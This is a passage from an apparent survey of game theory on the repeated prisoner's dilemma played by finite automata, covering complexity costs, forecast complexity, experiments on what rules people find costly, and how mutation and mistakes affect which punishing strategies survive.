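With k = 1,000, for example, each player draws from about 250 machines with just over a billion states each. If c is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, a machine costs 0.02 in total. The states needed to exploit one more version of the opponent would cost another 0.02 and earn at most 0.012.

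A fixed cost per state thus sustains an equilibrium that a tie-breaking cost would leave vulnerable to deviation. The cost stops a deviator from building the extra states needed to recognise fellow mutants in Cooper's model, or to identify the opponent's machine in Hernández and Solan's.

### What the theorem covers

As c falls, the players can use larger values of k while the total cost of each machine still shrinks to zero. Hernández and Solan call a payoff pair a *bounded computational capacity equilibrium payoff* if equilibrium payoffs approach it in this way. They prove that in a two-player game, every feasible pair that gives each player more than a certain minimum is such a payoff, provided these pairs fill an area, not just a line. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimum is 1, and the theorem restores the folk theorem's whole region except the edges where a player gets exactly 1. The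 same construction works when players discount the future, as δ approaches 1.

The minimum is the most a player can secure in one round against an opponent who commits to the most damaging single action. This threshold is high in games where a punisher would rather be unpredictable. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match, the other wins if they differ, and the loser pays the winner 1. Either player could secure 1 against a known move, so the minimum is 1 for both. No outcome gives both players more than 1, so the theorem does not apply. Hernández and Solan do not know whether players can carry out randomised punishments in this kind of equilibrium, and they have not ruled out equilibrium payoffs below the minimum.

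The proof does not extend to three or more players. Punishing one opponent may require a different action from punishing another. The players would have to play every punishment in the opening, because they would otherwise drop the states needed for it. Hernández and Solan see no clear way to build a machine that does this.

### Whether anyone would use such machines

Hernández and Solan call their machines outrageously large, and estimate that coming within 0.01 of a target payoff takes about a million states. For (7/6, 19/6), both limits on c can hold only if k is above 288, which means machines of roughly 25 million states. The players must also share a script that matches in every round. This weakens the story about salespeople and buyers. Ordinary differences in training would make a buyer uncertain about the seller, but they would also give the two players different scripts, so the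 players would keep returning to the threats. Hernández and Solan acknowledge that their definition does not cover how players came to have their machines, and suggest that it might need to include machine size.

This objection is much weaker against Cooper's result. The half-cooperating machine has four states and tolerates a cost of up to 0.083 per state, so it is hardly more contrived than Tat-for-Tit. Partial cooperation with equal payoffs therefore remains a serious possibility at realistic costs. Very low levels of cooperation need large machines, and the only machines known to support most unequal payoffs in the plain prisoner's dilemma are the enormous ones. The theorem shows that a small cost is not enough to exclude those payoffs, but it gives little reason to expect them.

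A good answer to the objection would bound the number of states needed to support a given payoff at a given cost. Hernández and Solan chose their phases partly to make the proof easier, and they note that the punishment in the three-action example could be much shorter. If a few dozen states were enough for most of the region at a cost of 0.001 each, the machines would look less contrived. If the number always ran into the millions, a modest cap on machine size would exclude most of the payoffs that randomising restores. The answer would also have to include a process of learning or selection that leads from machines of two or three states to the larger ones, with each step raising the payoff by at least the cost of the added states.

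## What should be charged for, and what people find costly

Hernández and Solan's machines are enormous mainly because they need a separate state for every round of punishment. How burdensome those states are depends on what players find difficult. Most models so far follow Rubinstein and charge players for the states in their own machines, and Banks and Sundaram also charge for transitions. Two other proposals change what players are charged for or when they simplify their machines, and both restore grim as an equilibrium. Experiments have also begun to measure which rules people will pay to avoid.

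### Charging for the forecast of the opponent

*Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* (Eliaz, 2003) places no penalty on the size of a player's own machine but assumes that players prefer a simple description of their opponent's machine. In Eliaz's example, an intelligence officer has worked out that the enemy plays grim. The officer's report will pass through many hands before it reaches the chief of staff, and someone may shorten it to "the enemy always cooperates". The officer would rather send a simpler report, even a false one, if it leads the chief of staff to the right action.

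Eliaz measures the complexity of a forecast with two counts:

- x is the number of links from one state to a different state.
- y is the number of states whose next state depends on the other player's move.

One machine is simpler than another if it scores lower on one count and no higher on the other. ALLC and ALLD score 0 on both counts, grim 1, and tit-for-tat and Tat-for-Tit 2.

A pair of machines passes Eliaz's test if each is a best reply to the other and neither player has a best reply that a simpler forecast would also justify. Simplicity only breaks ties in payoff. Eliaz uses the standard payoffs, and the results below assume patient players who discount the future.

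Two grim players pass Eliaz's test. Any forecast simpler than grim has y = 0, so it describes an opponent who never responds. The best reply to such an opponent is to defect every time, which averages little more than 1 against grim. To get the average of 3 from steady cooperation, a player has to know about the threat. In Rubinstein's model, the player with the punishing state bears its cost and gains nothing from it, whereas in Eliaz's model the cost falls on the player the threat deters, who needs the information.

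### Why only two patterns remain

Eliaz proves that every other pattern of play in the prisoner's dilemma fails. The proof depends on what happens in the first round.

If both players defect in the first round and player 1 cooperates later, player 2 can forecast that player 1 always cooperates, and plan to defect until player 1 defects, then follow the original plan. Against a player who always cooperates, the new plan defects forever, which is the best reply. Against player 1's actual machine, it produces the same play as the original plan, because player 1 defects in the first round. Tat-for-Tit, the machine that Binmore and Samuelson favour, is already a plan of this kind, so two copies of it fail Eliaz's test. The test accepts grim, which Abreu and Rubinstein's test rejects.

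If player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 in this round, so player 2's machine must give player 1 a reason to cooperate. The simplest threat is to keep defecting until player 1 cooperates. But a machine that does this is also a best reply to ALLD, against which it defects forever. Give and Take therefore fails, because player 2 can forecast that player 1 always defects.

**Both players cooperate, but player 2 defects later.** Player 2's last cooperative state before defecting needs one link to the next scheduled state and another to a punishment, so x is at least 2. Player 1 can use a simpler forecast, in which player 2 defects until player 1 has cooperated once, after which player 2 cooperates forever. This forecast scores 1 on both counts. Player 1 then plans to cooperate in the first round, defect forever if player 2 defected in that round, and otherwise continue as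 before. This plan is a best reply to both the forecast and player 2's real machine.

The last argument does not apply if cooperation never ends, because the forecast is no simpler than grim. The only remaining patterns are constant defection and constant cooperation, with payoffs of (1, 1) and (3, 3). Cooperation also requires grim's permanent punishment. A pair of tit-for-tat players does not qualify, because each could describe the other as playing grim, which is simpler, and still cooperate.

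These arguments rely on forecasts that are wrong from the first round. For example, a player who predicts constant cooperation immediately sees a defection. Such forecasts make some sense in the army example, where a new chief of staff takes over every round, but much less for someone who watches the same opponent throughout. Eliaz notes that a related model by Ran Spiegler requires forecasts to fit what the player has seen. Eliaz presents his own result as a criticism of the usual interpretation of Nash equilibrium, in which players reply to correct beliefs about each other.

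### The same charge in the game of chicken

In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Eliaz uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The one-shot game has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each of them one player defects while the other cooperates. In the ordinary repeated game, two patient grim players can also cooperate forever. But a player facing grim can forecast that the opponent always defects. The best reply to that forecast is to cooperate every time, which yields 1 instead of 0. Cooperating every time is also a best reply to grim, so the pair of grim strategies fails Eliaz's test.

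The same argument applies to any sequence with mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In those rounds, each player's move is the best reply to the opposite of the opponent's move. A player can therefore forecast the opposite of the opponent's actual moves in those rounds and leave out every threat. Only sequences of one-shot equilibria survive. The players can take turns defecting and average about 2.5 each, but they cannot get the 3 each that steady cooperation would give.

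The two sides also cannot cooperate by relying on the false forecast. If both officers reported that the enemy always defects, both armies would always cooperate, but each officer would then do better to report the truth so that their own side could defect.

### Simplifying only when it is safe

The cautious players in *Bounded rationality, strategy simplification, and equilibrium* still incur a complexity cost for their own machines. Chen calls a pair of machines a lean equilibrium if it is an equilibrium when only payoffs count, but would stop being one if either player switched to a simpler machine.

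When complexity is the number of states, two grim players pass this test, because the only one-state best reply to grim is ALLC, which would give the other player a reason to defect. Every equilibrium that passes Abreu and Rubinstein's test is also lean, so Tat-for-Tit and Give and Take survive as well. The unequal schedule with payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5 also survives, because player 2 now has a reason to keep count. Chen also shows that lean equilibria can produce any pair of rational payoffs inside the triangle with corners at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3). On the standard payoffs, that triangle covers three eighths of the folk theorem's region, whereas Abreu and Rubinstein's cross has no area. Players who understand deterrence can keep their threats, but the theory then predicts much less precisely which equilibrium they will choose.

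Chen also proposes two complexity measures that leave out some threats. A threat state is one that the machine never leaves and that holds the opponent to the payoff they can guarantee themselves, like grim's punishing state. The first measure counts only the other states, called normal states, and the second counts only transitions between normal states.

| Machine | States | Normal states | Normal transitions |
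|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Grim | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing grim with ALLC no longer reduces complexity on the first measure, and it increases complexity on the second, because ALLC has a normal transition for each of the opponent's moves while grim has one only for cooperation. Two grim players therefore remain in equilibrium even if each ignores how the other would react to a simpler strategy. These measures suit a threat to stop dealing with someone, which may take little effort to maintain, better than a threat that needs a standing army.

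The table shows which pairs of strategies survive under each approach when players are patient. Constant defection survives under all of them.

| What players try to keep simple | Grim | Tat-for-Tit | Give and Take | Schedule paying 3.5, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own states | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Their own states and transitions | No | No | No | No |
| Their forecast of the opponent | Yes | No | No | No |
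| Their own states, if simplifying is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their own normal states | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row is different, even though the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are the same throughout. Choosing between the rows requires evidence about what players find costly.

### What people pay to avoid

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) measured these costs with 275 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Subjects saw random letters one at a time and typed the response that a rule required. Under one rule, they had to type x until they saw a, then switch to y for the rest of the round. Each task had twenty responses, and a subject could earn money only by getting all of them right.

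Each subject first tried 14 rules. For each rule, they then stated the lowest payment they would accept to use it for ten more tasks instead of typing the same letter repeatedly for $2. The computer drew a payment between $2 and $6 for using the rule, and the subject accepted it only if it was at least their stated minimum. This gave subjects a reason to answer honestly. The rule's complexity cost is the amount they asked for above $2.

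In Oprea's estimates, each additional state raised the cost by $0.24 on average, and each transition beyond the one that every state needs raised it by $0.12. Rules ending in a state that the subject never had to leave cost about $0.20 less. Among subjects whose answers varied between rules, states raised the cost for almost 90% and transitions for about two thirds. The estimates were almost the same for subjects who rarely made mistakes, so they mostly reflect a dislike of complexity rather than fear of losing the payment.

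Several of the rules match strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as their wording in the online appendix to *What Makes a Rule Complex?* shows. The last column gives the share of subjects who made a mistake when they first used each rule.

| Rule | States | Extra transitions | Average cost | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | 1 | $0.69 | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 8% |
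| Same structure as win-stay, lose-shift and Tat-for-Tit | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 17% |
| Switch after seeing a letter three times | 4 | 4 | $1.23 | 7% |
| Four states that cannot be reduced | 4 | 4 | $1.73 | 16% |
| Tit-for-tat written out twice | 4 | 4 | $1.79 | 9% |

Grim and tit-for-tat both have two states, but Grim costs $0.31 less, a bigger difference than an extra state usually makes. Counting transitions distinguishes them, as do Eliaz's two counts. Tit-for-tat and Tat-for-Tit cost the same on average, but players made twice as many mistakes with Tat-for-Tit because of its structure. In tit-for-tat, the right response depends only on the latest letter, so one slip does not affect the next response. In Tat-for-Tit, a missed letter can leave the player in the wrong state for a long time.

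The last row of the table is evidence against measuring a strategy's complexity by its smallest machine, as Kalai and Stanford's count of continuations does. Subjects did not notice that the long version of tit-for-tat was equivalent to the short one, and the long version's cost was $0.79 higher. The way someone learns a strategy can therefore affect its cost as much as the strategy itself does.

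The number of states can also overstate how complex a rule is for people. The counting rule cost $0.50 less than the irreducible rule with the same number of states and transitions. Oprea concludes that people keep a running count in memory, which saves them about two states. Subjects only had to count to three, but the result suggests that a twenty-round punishment would be much easier for a person to carry out than a rule with twenty unrelated states. This makes Cooper's longer punishments look less contrived, though not those that last a billion rounds.

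Practice also lowered the cost. After ten more runs with a difficult rule, subjects who had made almost no mistakes at the start asked for $0.48 less to use it again, a reduction equal to the cost of two states. Only about half of this reduction remained when Oprea changed the letters but kept the rule's structure.

### Which measure fits best

Of the complexity measures in the theory, the results best fit one that counts both states and transitions, as Banks and Sundaram's does. A state weighs about twice as much as a transition. Under that measure, constant defection is the only equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

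But Oprea's experiment did not test Rubinstein's assumption that an unused state is as costly as a used one. The letters were random, so almost everyone who used the grim rule reached its second state within a few moves. From then on they could type one letter without watching for anything. In a cooperative relationship, a grim player has to keep watching for a defection that never comes, and the second state, which carries out the threat, goes unused.

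Rules with a final resting state were less costly, which gives some support to Chen's idea that permanent threats cost little. An extra state added only about $0.10 to the cost of such a rule, compared with $0.24 for other rules. Subjects still gave up $0.69 on average to avoid Grim.

Forecasting also seems to be costly, as Eliaz assumes. In one version of the experiment, 54 subjects saw all twenty letters at once and had to predict the last response of someone who followed the rule perfectly. Doing this mentally raised the average cost by $0.30, more than an extra state does.

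Subjects in that version already knew the rule. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, asked people to work out hidden machines from examples of their behaviour, which is closer to forecasting an unfamiliar opponent. Three of the machines had two states each, and the share of subjects who worked them out was 76% for the machine with two transitions, 35% for the one with three and 64% for the one with four. Neither the number of states nor the number of transitions predicts how hard these machines are to discover, so a measure of the cost of running a strategy may be a poor guide to the cost of forecasting it.

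### When cooperation becomes harder to carry out

*Strategic complexity and cooperation* (Jones, 2014) tested whether complexity affects choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the experiment, the action that counted as cooperation depended on a changing state, so subjects had to track the state to cooperate but not to always defect. This made them less likely to use cooperative strategies and more likely to use simpler, selfish ones.

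Cooperation also fell when the defecting action depended on the state and the cooperative action did not. This change makes punishment harder but leaves unconditional cooperation as simple as before. It also makes constant defection harder, which should discourage defection. The fall in cooperation therefore suggests that people consider how hard it is to punish, contrary to the measures that ignore the complexity of threats. Players may instead have doubted that their opponents would manage to punish them.

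Subjects with higher standardised test scores were more likely to cooperate. Jones takes this as a sign that greater cognitive ability makes people more willing to use complex strategies. But people with higher scores may also be better at seeing the long-term benefits of cooperation, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the changes to the game.

A later experiment removed the burden of tracking states instead of adding to it. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) gave subjects a simple bandit task, in which they chose repeatedly between options and learned about the uncertain rewards. The best rule was moderately complex, and most subjects used simpler rules that often earned less. When a computer organised past events for them, they switched to the best rule. This is good evidence that the effort of tracking states changes behaviour, but the task had no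 opponent, so subjects had no threats to maintain.

Tracking a state does not always prevent cooperation, however. In *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015), subjects played a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two possible states. They readily based their choices on both the current state and recent play, and tended towards conditional cooperation.

People also keep using strategies that contain threats. Oprea draws on a review by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, in which ALLD, grim and tit-for-tat together account for more than 70% of strategies in most studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All three have low complexity costs by Oprea's estimates. But if players dropped every response they didn't use, as the model with costly transitions assumes, grim and tit-for-tat should disappear from cooperative matches. Players may keep these strategies because they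 understand what a threat is for, as Chen assumes, or because enough opponents defect that the punishing states are still used.

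## Whether mutation and error keep punishments in use

Players may keep grim and tit-for-tat because they still meet defectors, and a short calculation shows how common those defectors must be. Suppose a share x of a population uses ALLD and everyone else uses grim or ALLC, with the standard payoffs and no discounting. Grim and ALLC both average 3 against themselves and each other. Against ALLD, grim averages 1 and ALLC averages 0. Grim therefore earns x more than ALLC overall, but its second state has a complexity cost of c, so grim does better than ALLC only while x is greater than c.

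If each state lowers a player's payoff by c = 0.01, one defector in a hundred is enough to make grim's punishing state worthwhile. But a population of grim players soon pushes the share of defectors below c, and ALLC then does better than grim. Punishing states can last only if something keeps producing defections. Mutation turns some players into defectors, and error makes cooperative players defect by accident. Random exploration by a learning program could have a similar effect.

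### A steady supply of defectors

Without new defectors, all three strategies do equally well in only one mixture, which contains a share c of ALLD and slightly less than two thirds ALLC. This mixture is unstable under the replicator dynamics that Schlag used, so any small disturbance grows into wider swings.

Mutation can stabilize the mixture. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on Cooperation and Competition*, Linster (1990) simulated all 26 strategies that machines with one or two states can play, using the standard payoffs. In each generation, a machine's share of the population is multiplied by the ratio of its payoff to the population's average payoff, and then a few players mutate. In a population of grim players, ALLD earns 1 while the average is 3, so ALLD loses two thirds of its share in each generation. If a fraction u of the population mutates to ALLD in each generation, ALLD's share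 settles at about 1.5u. Keeping that share above 1% requires a u of about 0.7%.

A smaller supply of defectors is enough to keep punishment in use if some players use ALLC, because defectors then earn more and last longer. With u = 0.1% and c = 0.01, Linster's growth rule gives a stable population of about 56% ALLC, 43% grim and 1% ALLD. Nearly everyone cooperates, and the benefit of grim's second state exactly equals its complexity cost. This balance holds only if u is above roughly 0.3c², and below that the swings return.

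Linster's simulations that gave one-state machines a bonus fit this condition. They used a mutation rate of 0.0001. With a bonus of 0.05, the balance would need a supply of about 0.00075, and the population cycled. ALLC spread, ALLD nearly took over, and then grim drove ALLD back. With a bonus of 0.1, ALLD took over and stayed.

When states carried no complexity cost and mutants kept arriving, grim was the most successful machine. In one version, mutants entered in groups that made up 1% of the population, and only grim and ALLC survived, with shares of 76% and 24%. Linster calls grim an "enforcer" because it keeps ALLD too rare to exploit the ALLC players.

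Repeated mutation also undermines the mixtures of machines that pass Binmore and Samuelson's test. Grim averages 2.5 against Tat-for-Tit, so it cannot invade a population made up entirely of Tat-for-Tit. But Tat-for-Tit averages 0.5 against grim, while other cooperative machines earn 3, so every failed invasion reduces Tat-for-Tit's share relative to theirs. After enough attempts, that share is small enough for grim to succeed. Binmore and Samuelson's test doesn't detect this because it is applied to one invasion at a time.

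Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that mutation can protect punishment in a model without complexity costs. In one version, a player who cooperates loses 0.7 and gives the other player 1. The population of 100 contains ALLD, ALLC and generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after cooperation and forgives one defection in ten. Against ALLD, an ALLC player loses 0.7 in every round, while a generous tit-for-tat player loses it in one round in ten. If a share x of the population defects, generous tit-for-tat therefore does better than ALLC by 0.63x, and a complexity cost above that amount would make it do worse.

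With mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, players cooperated in around 90% of rounds. Below 0.4%, almost everyone used ALLD almost all the time. When mutation is that rare, a cooperative population goes for long periods without defectors, and ALLC can replace generous tit-for-tat by chance. More frequent mutation also helps cooperators break into a defecting population. Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people try new strategies far more often than models with rare mutation assume.

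### How long each stage of the cycle lasts

In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a finite population with only three strategies: ALLD, ALLC and a tit-for-tat that pays a fixed complexity cost. Only ALLD does strictly better against itself than the other two do against it. The population nevertheless cycles from ALLD to tit-for-tat, then to ALLC, and back to ALLD.

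Van Veelen and García compare two steps in the cycle to explain where such a population spends most of its time. In a small population, one or two tit-for-tat mutants can be enough to pass the c/2 threshold for replacing ALLD, but a large population needs many at once. The step from tit-for-tat to ALLC depends mostly on luck, because ALLC's only advantage is that it saves the cost of one state. Small populations with low complexity costs therefore spend most of their time at tit-for-tat, and large populations with high complexity costs spend most of theirs at ALLD.

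Cycles can also occur without the randomness of a finite population. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a deterministic model of the same three strategies. For some combinations of the mutation rate and tit-for-tat's complexity cost, the strategies' shares rise and fall periodically, even if the only mutation is from one particular strategy to another.

### Mistakes that trigger every threat

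Mistakes can eventually trigger every punishment a strategy threatens, whereas mutants trigger only those that their own play happens to provoke. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, model players who occasionally make unintended moves. Both players see the move actually made. Complexity has no cost, but strategies must be finitely complex, and players care about long-run averages. Under these assumptions, they proved that any evolutionarily stable strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earns the full cooperative payoff.

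Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, illustrates the argument with a strategy that alternates between C and D and defects forever if anyone breaks the pattern. Two players who use it average a payoff of 2. If nobody makes mistakes, no mutant can do better against them, because breaking the pattern triggers permanent defection.

Suppose a mutant behaves like the residents until a mistake breaks the pattern. In the round after the mistake, it plays C as a signal. If the opponent also plays C in that round, the mutant cooperates from then on. Otherwise, it defects forever.

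| Match | Average before a mistake | Average after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Resident against resident | 2 | 1 |
| Mutant against resident | 2 | 1 |
| Resident against mutant | 2 | 1 |
| Mutant against mutant | 2 | 3 |

This is another version of the secret handshake, in which the mutants delay their signal. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, residents cannot punish the signal because the preference for simplicity has removed their unused threats. In Fudenberg and Maskin's model, residents keep their threats, but the mutants signal only when the residents are already carrying out their worst punishment.

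Bernergård (2010) summarises the general proof in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, and it works in the same way. A finitely complex strategy has a worst history, after which its users earn less than after any other. If its users do not cooperate fully in the long run after that history, mutants can signal to each other at that point, losing nothing against residents and gaining when they meet each other. A stable strategy must therefore return to cooperation after its worst history, and so after every history.

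This rules out grim and tit-for-tat. The table shows what happens after one player in a cooperating pair defects by mistake.

| Both players use | Play after the mistake | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | Both defect forever | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting until the next mistake | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect once, then cooperate | 3 |

In this version of win-stay, lose-shift, players also take account of their own mistakes. They cooperate if both made the same move in the previous round and defect if their moves differed. Maskin reports that this strategy is stable for payoffs equivalent to the standard ones.

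In some other games, inefficient play can survive because the punishment is efficient. In one of Maskin's examples, players get (2, 2) by repeating one pair of moves. If someone deviates, the deviator gets 1 in every later round and the other player gets 4. These payoffs add up to 5, the highest total any pair of moves gives, so mutants cannot coordinate on anything better after a deviation, and the strategy that yields (2, 2) is stable.

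### How common mistakes have to be

Fudenberg and Maskin assume that any move can go wrong after any history, but that mistakes are infinitely rare. As Bernergård explains, players first compare the payoffs that two strategies earn without mistakes. If these are equal, they compare payoffs after one mistake, then after two, and so on. Mistakes therefore only break ties, as complexity does under a lexicographic cost.

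A model that includes both complexity costs and mistakes has to rank them. Win-stay, lose-shift and ALLC earn the same in a cooperative population until someone makes a mistake. If complexity is the first tie-breaker, ALLC wins because it has fewer states. If mistakes come first, win-stay, lose-shift wins because after one mistake it keeps defecting against ALLC, which gets 0 in every round until another mistake occurs.

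No ranking is necessary when the probabilities and costs have actual values. Suppose each move goes wrong with a small probability p, so that a fraction of about 2p of rounds contain a mistake by either player. After the first mistake, an ALLC player loses about 3 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, this lowers ALLC's average payoff by about 6p/(1 − δ), as long as p is much smaller than 1 − δ. The punishing state is worth keeping if this loss exceeds c, so p must be above c(1 − δ)/6. With δ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, this threshold is about one mistake in 60,000 moves.

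Mistakes are a much stronger reason than mutation to keep a punishing state, because a mistake can occur in any match and lower payoffs in every later round, while a mutant defector affects only the players who meet it. Mistakes also prevent the drift towards unresponsive machines on which Volij's argument depends, since those machines no longer do as well as the originals.

But mistakes alone do not select cooperation. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that, when players always have some chance of making a mistake, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every history. ALLD meets this condition when players discount the future, because defecting is the best reply to it whatever has happened. But Maskin reports that if mistakes are rare but not infinitely rare, and players discount the future only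 slightly, stable strategies in the prisoner's dilemma must be almost fully cooperative. Mutants then lose little when they signal to ALLD and fail, and they can recover the loss when they meet each other. ALLD can still resist a small enough group of mutants, but the group needed to displace it gets smaller as players become more patient.

A similar process can occur when two people learn during a single repeated game. In *Learning to Forgive* (Norman 2006), each player forms a hypothesis about the other's strategy, plays nearly the best reply to it, and replaces it if it doesn't fit recent play. Two grim players eventually defect by mistake and get stuck in mutual defection. Neither then has much to lose by checking whether the other would cooperate again. If both try at the same time, cooperation can resume, and each becomes more confident that the other forgives mistakes.

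Norman proves that patient players who usually make only small changes to their hypotheses spend almost all their time near efficient equilibria in which players forgive mistakes. But their first escape from mutual defection may take a very long time, because both players must happen to try cooperating at the same time.

### Machines that evolve under complexity costs

Van Veelen and García study evolution among all finite machines, without mistakes but with a fixed cost per state. As in Schlag's model, ALLD resists direct invasion. With δ = 0.85 and c = 0.01, grim or tit-for-tat must make up more than 9.4% of the population to do better than ALLD, and most of this threshold comes from discounting.

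A population can nevertheless leave ALLD through an indirect invasion, in which a mutant with no advantage of its own spreads by luck and makes the population vulnerable to another mutant. For example, a machine that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move defects in every round against ALLD or itself, as ALLD would, so its only disadvantage is the complexity cost of its one extra state. If it becomes common, a mutant that always cooperates earns 0 against it in the first round and 3 in every later round. With δ = 0.85, the mutant averages 2.55 in these matches, while the residents average only 1 against each other.

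The first mutant succeeds less often when states cost more. In a standard model with 100 players, where each player's chance of reproducing is proportional to their payoff, a mutant with one extra state takes over an ALLD population 95% as often as a neutral mutant if c is 0.001. The figure falls to 58% if c is 0.01, and to about 0.01% if c is 0.1. The routes out of cooperation usually avoid this obstacle because they delete states or keep the same number.

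In van Veelen and García's simulations, cooperation rises towards its level without complexity costs as the cost of an extra state falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. With δ = 0.85 and c = 0.01, larger populations cooperate less, because luck has less influence in them and the small cost of an extra state matters more.

The simulated populations do not always cooperate, even with no discounting and no cost for extra states. Without that cost, machines such as Maskin's alternating strategy can keep the unused threats that prevent a secret handshake. The simulations do not include mistakes, which would give mutants a safe time to signal.

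Ho (1996), in *Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information Processing Costs*, also found that penalizing machine size reduced cooperation. Van Veelen and García put little weight on this result because the simulations lasted only 100 generations, which seems too few for enough transitions between equilibria.

### Machines that evolve under errors

Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, included errors but no complexity costs. Thirty machines with up to eight states each played 200-round games against each other and copies of themselves. Payoffs were standard, except that defecting against a cooperator gave 5 instead of 4. After each generation, the 20 best survived, and mutated copies of successful machines replaced the other ten. Each simulation lasted 500 generations.

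Machines made the wrong move in some simulations, misread the opponent's move in others, and did both in a third set. The table shows how often ALLD was the winning machine in 30 simulations at each error rate.

| Error rate | Wrong moves only | Misread moves only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 3% | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| 4% | 9 | 19 | 25 |
| 10% | 25 | 26 | 27 |

Machines became smaller as errors became more common, even though the simulations did not penalize extra states. With both kinds of error at a rate of 2%, a one-state machine won half the simulations. Machines that evolved under higher error rates answered cooperation with cooperation less often and defection with defection more often. Errors kept these machines' punishments in use but also made the machines less forgiving.

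These results and Fudenberg and Maskin's rest on very different assumptions, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Fudenberg and Maskin's results apply only when mistakes are very rare. At Ioannou's 2% error rate, each machine makes about four wrong moves and misreads about four of its opponent's moves per match. Misreading also prevents the players from agreeing about what has happened, and Fudenberg and Maskin's mutants need that agreement to recognise the right moment for their signal. At a 1% error rate, the winning machines were varied, and all of them responded to their opponents.

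Errors alone may not explain why ALLD did so well. Ioannou calculates that, with both error rates at 2%, two tit-for-tat machines among 28 ALLD machines earn more than ALLD (1.10 against 1.07). But the simulations also produced many untested mutants. Under Ioannou's mutation rule, about a quarter of the new copies of a two-state machine would change in a part the machine uses, or roughly 8% of the population in each generation. Tkadlec and colleagues found that cooperation in a population of 100 does best with mutation rates of 1% to 3% when players respond only to the last move. ALLD is the best reply to opponents that do not respond sensibly, and Ioannou found that higher mutation rates favoured it even more.

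### Equilibria that gradual evolution cannot reach

A population can also lack punishments because they never evolved. André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, argues that many equilibria of repeated games are arbitrary, because each player's behaviour is useful only if others already behave the same way. If everyone else cooperates only on odd days, a player benefits from doing the same, but the ability to tell odd days from even ones is useless until others behave this way. Evolution can maintain such an equilibrium but cannot build it through small steps that are each useful when they appear.

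In the simplest case, the ancestors behave in the same way in two situations, and a mutant behaves differently in each. The mutant's strategy can evolve only if it meets three conditions:

- It earns more against the ancestors than they earn against each other.
- It earns more against them than a simpler mutant that always behaves as it does in the first situation.
- It earns more against them than a simpler mutant that always behaves as it does in the second situation.

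For larger strategies, André measures the distance between two machines by aligning them as closely as possible and counting the remaining differences. A new machine must earn strictly more against the current one than any machine closer to the current one does. Evolution can take several such steps, but a population that starts in equilibrium stays there.

These conditions make it hard for threats to evolve in the prisoner's dilemma. Against ALLC, tit-for-tat averages 3, but the simpler ALLD averages 4. Against ALLD, tit-for-tat never earns more than ALLD. ALLD is the best reply to any opponent whose moves do not depend on what the other player does, so a threat cannot evolve in one step from an ancestor that always behaves the same way. A threat can evolve only if opponents already respond to the other player's behaviour for some other reason.

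Charging for states removes a capacity that is no longer useful, whereas André's conditions prevent the capacity from evolving before it is useful. Grim fails in Rubinstein's model because its punishing state is unused. In André's theory, large machines have no running cost, so a population that starts with grim can keep it indefinitely, and the prediction depends on where evolution begins.

André also gives little weight to interactions between rare mutants, because the selection they cause is weak and proportional to how common the mutants are. Under these conditions, the first step of an indirect invasion is impossible because the mutant has no advantage when it first appears. Yet such steps occur in van Veelen and García's simulations. With c = 0.001 and a population of 100, a mutant with one useless extra state spreads almost as often as a neutral one. In a population of 10,000, it spreads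 about 2,000 times less often than a neutral one, so André's restriction is more realistic for large populations.

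## How many cooperative rules are equally simple

Mutation and mistakes can keep a punishing state in use, but they do not determine which punishing rule a population or a learner will adopt. Neither does a preference for small machines if several cooperative rules need equally small ones. Exactly four such rules have two states, and they differ in how they return to cooperation after a defection.

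### Counting the two-state strategies

A second state is useful only if one state plays C and the other plays D. Each state has one transition for when the opponent plays C and one for when the opponent plays D. Each of these four transitions can lead to either state, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sets of transitions. The machine can start in either state, so there are 32 machines. Eight of them never leave their starting state and behave like ALLC or ALLD. The other 24 all play different strategies, and adding ALLC and ALLD gives 26. Linster simulated the same 26.

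Half of the 24 start by cooperating. Their next move depends on whether each transition from the cooperating state, c, leads back to c or to the defecting state, d.

| Next state from c, after opponent's C / D | Number of strategies | Two copies playing each other |
|---|---|---|
| c / d | 4 | Cooperate forever |
| d / c | 4 | Defect in the second round |
| d / d | 4 | Defect in the second round |

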